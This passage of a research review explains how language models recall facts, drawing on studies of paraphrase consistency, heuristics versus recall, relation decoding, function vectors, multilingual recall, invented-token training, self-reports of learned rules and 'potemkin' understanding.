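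Not all of these changes involve facts that the model knows. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gave answers in more than one category for 47% of the questions but was right only about 1% of the time, so it was probably switching mostly between a wrong answer and no answer. Larger Qwen models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but the problem remained in both. The study doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may be even more consistent.

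Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to any one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge, but more wordings also give it more chances to guess correctly. When they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each question before answering, the main effect was that it declined fewer questions. Its right answers rose from 9% to 12% and its wrong answers from 40% to 68%.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

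Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted model predictions by how the model probably reached them. They tested GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and asked three things about each prediction:

1. Does it complete a fact? The prediction must be of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace.
2. Is the model confident? The same answer must be among its top three for at least five wordings of the question.
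3. Does it rely on a heuristic, or rule of thumb? Saynova and colleagues looked for overlap between the answer and the subject's name, for name cues like those in Poerner and colleagues' test, and for answers that the model also favoured when "he", "she" or "it" replaced the subject.

Most of the prompts combined ParaRel wordings with one of seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and "capital of". The guesswork class used real but obscure subjects, and an answer had to appear for only one wording. The heuristics class used invented names, which the models could not have memorised. The exact recall class required a subject with a popular Wikipedia page, a correct answer and no cue detected by the filters. Ordinary sentences from Wikipedia served as a comparison.

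The table gives examples and results for GPT-2 XL. The last column shows how much the probability of the answer fell when Saynova and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject.

| Class | Example | Prompts | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | 1,000 | 7% |
| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" (he was from Philadelphia) | 3,282 | 40% |
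| Heuristics | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | 8,352 | Little or none |
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 | 80% |

They also used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts a run by adding noise to the subject. For exact recall, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name. For guesswork and ordinary text, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. No position stood out for heuristics. Tests on the Llama models led to the same conclusions.

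When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three kinds of fact completion in equal parts, the average result looked much like exact recall, although two-thirds of the cases were something else. This matters because earlier research on where models store facts used 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and treated them all as recall. Saynova and colleagues found possible heuristics in 510 of these and estimated that only about 478 were likely exact recall.

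However, the exact-recall subjects are real and well known, while the heuristics subjects don't exist, so part of the internal difference between the classes may come from how familiar the names are. The results also don't show what happens with Jean Marais, where the fact and the name cue give the same answer. Saynova and colleagues don't explain why blocking attention to the name only slightly lowered the probability of the heuristics answers, even though a name cue has to come from the name.

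The filters also missed some cues. GPT-2 XL answered confidently in 1,771 cases where the name was invented and the filters detected no cue. For example, it linked "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Some answers in the exact-recall class may have similar hidden causes, although choosing well-known subjects makes this less likely.

### When an answer depends on the relation

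Recall by name can use words without being shallow. A person who knows Japan's capital also hears the question and gives the answer in words. A model may have learned to produce "Tokyo" from "Japan" and "capital" together, and if the answer depends on both in the right way, the model is using the relation.

Zhang and colleagues set a higher standard by also requiring a model to use a fact in reversed and two-step questions. A model that fails these questions didn't necessarily get its original answer from word association, since it may have learned to use the relation in only one direction.

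Three tests together give good evidence that an answer depends on the relation and on the entity:

- The answer survives paraphrase. This rules out a memorised sentence and a default tied to one wording. It doesn't rule out name cues, since the name stays the same, and Saynova and colleagues' heuristic answers were stable across at least five wordings.
- The answer changes when the relation changes. A model should answer "Ottawa" for Canada's capital and "Toronto" for its largest city. Japan is a poor choice for this test because Tokyo is both. A name cue can pass, since a model that takes Ceccaldi for an Italian can answer "Italian" for his language and "Italy" for his country.
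- The answer holds for names that give no cue. Names that point to the wrong answer, such as Ceccaldi's, are even better. Another option is to change the entity's name and keep the entity.

The questions should also have many different right answers, as in Cao and colleagues' set, so that a default can't succeed often.

A model that knows a fact can still fail a test of it if the new wording is unclear or calls for "Islamic" where the answer key has "Islam". If a model knows that Jean Marais spoke French and also associates "Jean" with French, both may contribute to its right answer. That answer is weak evidence of knowledge because the association alone could have produced it.

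## How a model computes the relation, the language and the answer

The model predicts the next word at the last token of the prompt, such as "is" in "The capital of Japan is". For the answer to depend on both the entity and the relation, information about both must reach that token. By blocking attention and patching hidden states, researchers have worked out roughly when each piece of information gets there.

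### Three steps of recall

The best-known account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, early open models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. For each model they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple". On their account, recall has three steps:

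1. The hidden state at the last token of the subject's name gathers many attributes of the subject.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. The last token uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's hidden state.

To see what the subject's hidden state contained, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into words the way the model converts its final layer. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. That share fell by about 88% when they switched off several consecutive early feed-forward sublayers, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention instead.

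To find the order of the next two steps, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen tokens over several layers in a row. Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but at later layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

Attention does most of the extraction in these models. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's output at the last token, compared with 31% for the feed-forward layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was picking it out from many candidates.

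This account calls for caution. The GPT-2 prompts appear to be the ones Saynova and colleagues studied, and they thought fewer than half of those were exact recall. Converting a middle layer into words is only an approximation, and models differ in how much each part matters. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward parts are important in GPT-type models, but finds that attention matters more in Qwen-type models.

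### Relations as linear maps

The third step has to turn the hidden state of Miles Davis into "trumpet" when the prompt asks for his instrument. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations a simple formula approximates this:

$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

Here $s$ is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer and $o$ is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the answer. Each relation has its own matrix $W$ and vector $b$, which are the same for every subject.

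Suppose, as an invented example, that a country's hidden state has just two numbers, the first for its capital and the second for its language, with France at (1, 5) and Japan at (2, 6). Then $W=(1\;\;0)$ selects the capital, giving 1 for France and 2 for Japan, and $W=(0\;\;1)$ selects the language, giving 5 and 6. The parallelogram rule for word vectors is the special case in which $W$ leaves $s$ unchanged and the relation is only the step $b$. Adding $b$ moves every country in the same way, so it can't select one attribute and drop the rest. In the researchers' tests, the parallelogram rule matched the model's answers less well than the full formula.

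Hernandez and colleagues built each map without training, by calculating how small changes in $s$ would change $o$ for eight examples of the relation and averaging the results. They then enlarged $W$ by a constant factor, because the averages underestimated how much $o$ changes. Their main tests used GPT-J and 47 relations, limited to facts that the model recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects.

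Some relations did not fit a linear map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method gave the same answer for more than 6% of them. The relations that fitted worst had people or companies as their answers, perhaps because there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. A model can therefore recall a fact reliably without anything like a linear map for the relation.

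To check whether the model uses anything like these maps, Hernandez and colleagues ran them backwards. If $o$ is the final state for Miles Davis and $o'$ the one for Cat Stevens, who played the guitar, then

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o'-o)$$

is the change to Miles Davis's hidden state that should make the model answer "guitar". For almost every relation, edits of this kind succeeded more often than the map had matched the model's own answers. This is good evidence that the maps capture something that affects the output.

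The maps may capture something broader than a relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. In a set of 79 relations chosen to overlap in meaning, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, each right about 65% of the time. Maps that lead to a country also worked for one another. Christ and colleagues found the same pattern in three open models of 6 to 20 billion parameters. They conclude that a map extracts a property, such as "country", whatever the subject's relation to it. If so, a map that leads from Paris to France may not distinguish "is the capital of" from "is in".

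More recent work has found linear structure that the original method missed. Hernandez and colleagues reported that their maps could not reach the output vector of the answer word, as opposed to the hidden state that leads to it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained probes on many more examples per relation and found a linear link to the output vector that held for subjects left out of the training. The probes did best on people and worst on films. As with other probes, this doesn't show whether the model uses the link.

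### Function vectors

A linear map describes how a model gets from a subject to an answer once the relation is settled. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for whatever tells the model which relation to apply. They worked with individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For capitals, the method goes as follows:

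1. Give the model prompts with several country–capital pairs followed by a country on its own. Record what each head adds at the last token, and average this over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the capitals in other prompts, so that the pairs no longer show the relation.
3. While the model processes a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the right capital rises.
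4. Repeat this for every head and for many tasks, and keep the heads that help most across tasks (ten in GPT-J).

The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of the averages for the chosen heads $A$:

$$v_t=\sum_{a\in A}\bar a^{\,t}.$$

Todd and colleagues then gave the model a country's name with no examples and no mention of capitals, and added the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way up the network. Across six tasks, including capitals, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They counted only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The model therefore still has to recall the fact once the vector has supplied the task.

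A function vector differs from the fixed step between words in the parallelogram rule. A fixed step from "hot" to "cold" would lead further away from "hot" if repeated from "cold", so it couldn't turn each word into the other. But adding the function vector for opposites to prompts such as "The word 'x' means" raised the share that GPT-J completed with the opposite of the word from 1.5% to 55%. Function vectors also have little effect in the late layers, which suggests that they set off a later computation instead of containing its result.

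The method works less well in some newer models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors in the Qwen3 family mostly work when taken from the token just before the answer and have little effect when taken from elsewhere in the prompt. It also reports that the vectors tested in Gemma 3 did not make the model perform the task without examples.

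### Examples and instructions

A model can infer the capital relation from pairs such as Japan–Tokyo and Chile–Santiago, or read it in an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city: Egypt"). In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) asked whether both kinds of prompt produce the same function vector.

They extended Todd and colleagues' method to instructions, using unrelated text in place of the shuffled examples. Their main models were Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, each before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Over about 50 simple tasks, instructions produced usable function vectors, which raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

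Prompts with examples and prompts with instructions mostly rely on different attention heads. Of the 20 heads that mattered most for each kind of prompt, the two kinds shared seven in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs for the two kinds of prompt were also more alike. Heads found with instructions were fairly useful for building vectors from examples, but heads found with examples were less useful for building vectors from instructions.

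Adding both vectors at once usually raised accuracy more than adding one. The two vectors could carry different information, but part of the gain may come from a stronger push in the same direction, since adding the same vector twice did about as well for some models. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method failed to find. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a model that can infer "capital of" from examples uses the same machinery when it reads the word "capital".

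### The relation before the answer

Blocking attention shows when the last token needs information from other words, but not what its hidden state contains afterwards. To find out, Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, patched the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another at every second layer. The experiments covered four open models and eight kinds of fill-in-the-blank prompt. In three kinds, the answer was a fact (a capital, an official language or a chemical symbol). In the other five, it was a word form, such as a verb's past tense, or an opposite.

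In the relation test, the two prompts share an entity. Agarwal copied the state from "The official language of France is" into "The capital of France is" and checked whether the answer became "French". In the entity test, the prompts share a relation, so a state copied from "The capital of Japan is" should change the answer to "Tokyo". The table shows the first layer at which each kind of transfer succeeded more than 40% of the time and did so again at the next layer tested.

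| Model | Layers in the model | Relation transfers from | Entity transfers from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

The relation test has a weakness, because the copied state might already contain the answer "French". Agarwal therefore also took the state from "The official language of Japan is" and placed it in "The capital of France is". There are three informative outcomes:

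- "Paris" means that the copied state made no difference.
- "French" means that it carried the relation, which the model then applied to France.
- "Japanese" means that it carried the answer from the other prompt.

In the middle layers, the usual result was "French". At the layer where this effect peaked, each model applied the copied relation to the original entity in 79% to 86% of cases and gave the other prompt's answer in at most 11%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the peak was at layer 14, where the two rates were 82% and 4%. In later layers, the usual result became "Japanese", starting at about the depth where entity transfer began to work.

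This is strong evidence that the relation has its own effect on the answer. The receiving prompt still contains the words "capital" and "France", so a simple link between "France" and "Paris" can't explain why the answer becomes "French". The middle-layer state seems to represent something like "language of" without yet being tied to Japan.

Information about the country is available much earlier, at the country's own token. When Agarwal copied the hidden state at that token, the answer changed to match the new country in 90% to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers. Copying the last token's state at those layers worked only about 2% of the time. In the late layers the pattern reversed. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which attributes build up at the subject's token before the model extracts them at the last token.

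The title uses the word "entity", but a late state that produces "Japanese" may contain the finished answer rather than the entity Japan, and the test can't distinguish the two. Late layers are also easy to disturb, since even states from unrelated prompts replaced the original answer more than 90% of the time. But those unrelated states almost never produced the middle-layer pattern, in which the model applies a new relation to the original entity.

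The order is more reliable than the layer numbers. It held in all four models when Agarwal set the threshold from 20% to 50%. But for Llama-3.2-3B, raising the threshold from 40% to 50% moved the start of relation transfer from layer 6 to layer 14 and cut the gap from 12 layers to 4. The models had only about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the experiments did not include ordinary questions or longer texts.

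Models retrieve facts stated in the prompt differently from facts stored in their weights. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the last token's state changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Adding the average change to that state for a question about a new list, with new names and foods, made the model answer from the second fact instead of the first. With lists of four facts, such shifts from one position to another led to the intended answer in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. The state appears to mark a fact's place in the list more than the name in the question. A fact recalled from the weights has no place in a list, so the model has to rely more on the name.

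### When the output language enters

A multilingual model also has to determine the language of its answer. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) studied this in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. XGLM and EuroLLM have the usual decoder-only design, in which a single stack of layers reads the prompt and continues it. The third model, mT5, is an encoder-decoder, in which one stack reads the whole prompt and a second stack writes the answer using the first one's final output.

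Researchers copied the last token's hidden state from an English prompt into another prompt at the same layer. By varying what the two prompts shared, they could tell what the state contained.

| The state comes from | It goes into | Informative answer | What the state carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | The relation, but not yet the answer |
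| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is") | "París" | The relation, but not yet the output language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is") | "Berlin", without the Spanish accent | The output language, but not yet the answer |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation reached the last token first, followed by the output language and then the answer. The third test rarely produced "París", which would have meant that the answer came before the language.

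These results suggest that the two models represent relations in much the same way across languages. Given a state formed by an English prompt, a model could apply "capital of" to a country named in Spanish and still answer in Spanish. For some languages, a middle-layer state from an English prompt with the same relation even raised the probability of the right answer. But extracting the answer seems to depend on the language, since the output language is already in place by then.

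In mT5, the relation and the language reached the last token at around the same layers, so answers such as "París" in the second test were very rare. Fierro and colleagues suggest that mT5's second stack does not need to collect the relation and the language in stages, because each of its layers has access to the first stack's finished output. They could not tell whether mT5 represents the relation and the language separately.

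Only part of Geva and colleagues' account held for these models. The subject's information again reached the last token late, but blocking the other words had effects in both early and late layers. The feed-forward parts also did much of the extraction in XGLM and EuroLLM. The results cover only facts that the models recalled correctly, and some languages had few or none. XGLM had only 116 usable facts in Korean, and the researchers left that language out of its analysis. The copied state always came from an English prompt, so the tests don't show whether a state from a Korean prompt would work as well in an English one.

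### The order in translation

A related experiment seemed to show the opposite order. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, had Llama 2 7B translate single words after five solved examples. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the last token's state from the first prompt into the second.

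Up to layer 11, the model still produced the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 to 16 it produced "limone", Italian for "lemon", and after that "libro", Italian for "book". The model therefore determined the output language before the concept.

Fierro and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. In their view, the model first forms a function at the last token, then applies it to the word or entity in the prompt. When a model recalls a capital, the function starts as "capital of", and the model adds the language later. When a model translates, the function is "translate into Italian", so it includes the language from the start.

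The two results are also closer than they seem, because the output language came before the answer in both experiments. Dumas and colleagues compared the language with the concept to be translated, which corresponds to the answer in a recall task. Recall differs in having a separate relation, which came before the language.

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the model represents a concept separately from its language. They averaged the hidden states for a word such as "book" across several languages and inserted the average into a translation prompt. Llama 2 7B translated better from the average than from a single language's state. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a useless mixture. The finding held in six other models, including Llama 2 70B, and supports the idea that words from different languages can lead to a shared representation,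 at least when they are common and have direct translations.

### Where the process fails

Models often recall a fact in English but not in another language, and the error can occur at more than one stage. For example, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. In the middle layers, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in English, but the model's final answer was the Chinese word for "Toronto".

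Researchers compared the model's hidden states for questions in different languages to find the stages of its computation. States for different relations began to diverge around layer 9 of 32, and states for different entities with the same relation around layer 12. States for the same question in two languages stayed similar until about layer 28. This suggests that the model first processes the relation, then finds the answer in a form largely shared across languages, and finally converts it into the language of the question.

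This order seems to conflict with Fierro and colleagues' finding that the output language comes before the answer. The results may differ because the methods detect different things. A hidden state can most resemble the English word "Ottawa" while already carrying the information that the answer should be in Chinese. The logit lens would show the resemblance to "Ottawa", and patching would reveal the information about the language. Training data may matter too, since about 90% of Llama 2's was English. In BLOOM, a smaller model trained on a more even mix, the middle layers favoured words from several European languages.

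Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, counted failures at each stage in Llama-3.2-3B, using ten relations and prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered only 21.3% of the prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer ranked first in the logit lens around layer 21, but the model did not translate it correctly. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first.

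Wang and colleagues put more weight on failures of conversion, but they studied questions the model had answered correctly in English. Lu and colleagues counted all errors, which may include errors on facts the model could not recall in English either. The larger share of early failures they found therefore doesn't show that most gaps between languages arise early.

A weak signal for the relation may explain some of the early failures. At layer 16, the English word for the relation (such as "religion") was the top word at the last token for 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages. Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states from prompts with five solved examples, across all relations and languages, and added the average at an early layer. The relation word then appeared more often, and so did the right English answer. The average mixes ten relations, so it can't specify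 which one a prompt requires and probably strengthens recall in general.

The conversion failures were not simply due to an inability to translate. When Lu and colleagues asked the model to translate the expected answers, it got 56% right. They then calculated the average difference between its hidden states during translation and during recall, and added this difference while the model processed the recall prompts. Among cases where the English answer was already correct, the share converted correctly rose from 40% to 68%.

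Using both additions raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by almost 38 points in the weakest language. Putting five solved examples in the prompt worked even better. The study covers only one small model, but it shows that a model can give a wrong answer in Korean even when it has the fact and can translate the word.

Further training can reduce the same kind of failure. *PolyFact* (2026) examined a base model in which the right answer often ranked high in English in the later layers while its form in the target language stayed low. It then used reinforcement learning to reward consistent answers across languages. In the two examples it traced after this training, the target-language form began to rise in earlier layers and overtook the English form before the final layer.

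## A relation without its name, and a name without the relation

Using a relation and understanding the word for it seem to be partly separate abilities. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues found that models mostly rely on different attention heads when they infer "capital of" from examples than when they read it in an instruction. A model might therefore know which things belong together without having a word for the relation, or have the word but be unable to use the relation, and experiments have produced both cases.

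### Pairs with a meaningless label

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, taught language models invented facts without putting the relation into words. They used five relations, including "capital" and "mother", with 100 facts for each. One fact gave an invented country, Kalindor, the real Polish town of Nowy Targ as its capital. The training had two phases:

1. Memorisation: the model trained on strings such as "Kalindor X Nowy Targ", where X stands for a new token with no meaning. Each relation had its own token, and the model usually went through the facts 20 times.
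2. Naming: the model trained on some of the same facts in an ordinary wording, such as "The capital of Kalindor is Nowy Targ".

Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. After memorisation alone, it answered 36% of ordinary questions about the facts correctly. In the naming phase, it trained once on each of 50 facts per relation, all in the same wording. Its accuracy on the other facts then rose to 76%, on questions in ten wordings it had not trained on. All eight models tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved in the same way.

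For the relation between a book and its author, training on one fact was enough for the model to answer most questions in new wordings. After 20 passes of memorisation, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B eight times on a single book in a single wording. It then answered 76% of these questions, compared with 98% when this naming phase used 50 books. The facts had to be well memorised first: with one book, Llama 2 7B reached 81% after 20 passes of memorisation but only 44% after five.

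The model must have learned what an author is from its original training, because one example can't teach it that. The example only had to link the token X to that relation.

The scoring was generous: an answer counted if the right name appeared anywhere in a 50-token continuation. After memorisation, the subject's name alone was always enough to produce the right name, presumably because the model continued "Kalindor" with the rest of the memorised string. After naming, the model also gave the right name 26% of the time when the subject was followed by small talk, such as a question about the weather. A stricter measure is the probability of the right answer as the very next words. This rose from about 0 to 17% in new wordings and stayed at about 0 after small talk. Naming did make the model respond to the question, but the effect was weaker than the 76% suggests.

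Small talk is also an easy control. A harder one would be to ask for Kalindor's largest city and see whether the model answers Nowy Targ again. Each invented subject had only one fact of its own, so the model could have learned to answer any sensible question about Kalindor with the same name.

### Changes in the hidden states

To see how the model organised the facts, Wu and colleagues took the last hidden state for strings such as "Kalindor X". They measured how similar these states were within a relation and subtracted how similar they were between relations:

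$$\Delta = \text{average similarity within relations} - \text{average similarity between relations}.$$

The difference was 0.058 before training, 0.191 after 20 passes of memorisation and 0.258 after naming. The researchers conclude that the model had begun to group facts by relation before it saw any word for the relation.

The grouping could also have a simpler cause. All the strings about capitals ended in the same token and led to the name of a place, and a last-layer state mostly reflects what comes next. A comparison with ordinary questions is more informative. Naming raised the similarity between the states for "Kalindor X" and for new wordings of the question from 0.58 to 0.71, while the similarity to small talk stayed at 0.50. This suggests that the model had linked the token to the relation. The researchers did not patch the states, so we don't know whether the similarity helps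 to produce the answers.

### Other languages, reversed questions and two steps

Wu and colleagues repeated the test in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese after an English-only naming phase. When they translated the questions but left the entities' names unchanged, the model still recalled many of the facts. The right answers had the highest probability in English, followed by Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese. When they also translated the names, the model failed to recall the facts.

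The relation therefore carried over to other languages, but the entities did not. We might expect the relation to carry over, given Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues' finding that models represent relations similarly across languages. Invented names are a particularly hard case because the model had never seen their translations, whereas it has seen "Japan" and "Japon" in many similar texts. The model could also have failed because it recognised the subject but answered with the object's original name.

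Models often fail when a question reverses a fact they have learned. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise 100 mother-child pairs, then trained it on half of the pairs in the form "B is the child of A". Its accuracy on the reversed form of the other half rose from 0 to 26%. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on sentences that state the fact in words) reached 1%.

They also tested whether the model could combine two facts, for example that A is B's mother and that B went to a certain school. When asked where A's child went to school, the model was right 14% of the time without extra memorisation of the mothers, and 36% of the time after 20 passes. This is weak evidence that memorisation helps with reasoning, because accuracy was still 14% after 15 passes and only rose from 8% to 16% on a multiple-choice version with 100 options.

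When the researchers put the original facts in the prompt, the model got 100% of the reversed questions and 95% of the two-step questions right, so it could clearly use both relations. It had difficulty recalling the facts from its weights when given a different starting point.

### Working out what a name stands for

In these experiments the researchers supplied the meaning of the token. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could work out a meaning that no training example stated. They trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". These names stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from these five, so the model could not simply pick a close neighbour.

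The models named the right city 56% of the time when asked what the code stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. They could also use what they had worked out to answer multiple-choice questions about local food. The wrong options came from neighbouring countries, and the models gave the right food an average probability of 57%.

GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the city when up to 200 of the training examples were put in the prompt. This is the opposite of what happened with the mothers and children, but there the prompt stated the facts outright, whereas here the model had to combine many distances without writing anything down. Treutlein and colleagues take the failure as a sign that the models had identified the cities during training, instead of remembering individual distances and combining them when asked.

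They found similar results for rules. They gave 19 arithmetic functions random names such as "rkadzu" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict their outputs. Afterwards, the models could write correct definitions of most of the simple functions, such as $x+14$, and could work backwards from an output to the input. The models had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition. The researchers describe the ability as unreliable overall, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both.

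### Reporting a learned rule

Models can sometimes also describe the rules they follow when making choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to prefer risky options. When asked about their attitude to lotteries, the models called themselves risk-seeking.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested more detailed self-reports. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed random numerical weights, as if a flat-hunter counted size twice as much as price. The models could report the weights fairly accurately, although they had seen only the choices. Training the models to report the weights for some kinds of choice also improved their reports about others.

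A model can give an accurate report without examining its own choices. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that adding a single vector to a model's hidden states reproduced nearly all the effect of this kind of training. The vector seems to work like the function vectors that make a model apply a relation. If it strengthens the idea of risk in general, it could make both risky choices and the word "risky" more likely. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the ability to describe a learned habit was specific to each kind of task, so a model that can describe one habit may be unable to describe another.

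The ability to state a rule predicts the ability to use it more strongly in people than in language models. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested this with text games whose rules the players had to discover. The rank correlation between stating the rules well and playing efficiently was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models. A model can sometimes succeed in these games by reusing examples it has seen, without working out the rule.

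### Definitions without use

When asked to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, GPT-4o correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme and the second and fourth lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in this scheme with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this example to introduce a general kind of failure, which they named after Potemkin villages, façades with no houses behind them. Their definition starts from the fact that an exam can test people with a few well-chosen questions, because people misunderstand concepts in regular ways. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every poem.

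In their notation, an interpretation $f$ gives each possible use of a concept the value 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect), and $f^*$ is the right interpretation. A keystone $S$ is a smallest set of questions that only a person with the right interpretation would answer correctly throughout. A model has potemkin understanding if

$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for every } x \text{ in } S,\quad \text{but}\quad f\neq f^*.$$

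Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they made mistakes with concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
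|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 28% |
| Generation | Invent a game in which one player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku with a missing section | 40% |

The published rate for classification is 55%, because the researchers doubled it so that random guessing would score 100%.

The definition of a potemkin applies to concepts, not single facts, so naming the wrong capital for Burkina Faso is not necessarily one. In the rhyme example, GPT-4o's later answer shows that it had the information it needed about the sounds, so it was not missing a fact.

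### Objections to the potemkin tests

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a correct definition doesn't show understanding even in people. The study it criticises had no human participants for comparison, so it can't show that the models' mistakes differ from people's. The post's author guesses that people would still do better, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

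The post also objects that the doubling exaggerates the failures. This is fair for classification, but the post halves the rates for generation and editing too. The note to the study's table mentions doubling only for classification, so the post's figure of about 20% for the other two tasks is too low.

Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection about definitions. In a further analysis, they required a model to give the definition and classify several examples correctly before testing it on ten more. This improved the results only modestly. To show that the tasks were not too hard, they gave examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Neither the analysis nor the examples replace a test with people. Some of the labels are also open to dispute, because the examples of psychological bias came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether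 they are overreacting, and experts had to judge which biases the posts showed.

In another test, which didn't depend on outside labels, they asked a model for an example or non-example of a concept, then separately asked it to classify what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in only about 2%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 made as many mistakes as the other models on the main tasks, and more than most on editing. It may have consistently misunderstood some concepts, or consistently disagreed with the people who labelled the answers.

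Contradictions can also arise from slips that have little to do with the concept, since anyone who knows what a third cousin is could still lose count of the generations. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then rejected its own answer.

### Tests on newer models

More recent tests suggest that the gap between stating and applying a rule depends heavily on the task and on whether the model can reason before it answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models lists of 15 words and simple rules such as "contains a double letter". They scored the answers from 0 to 1, with penalties for missing and wrong words. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters scored about 0.99 when they wrote the rule as a small program. When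 they listed the matching words without reasoning first, the smallest model scored 0.26 and the largest 0.48.

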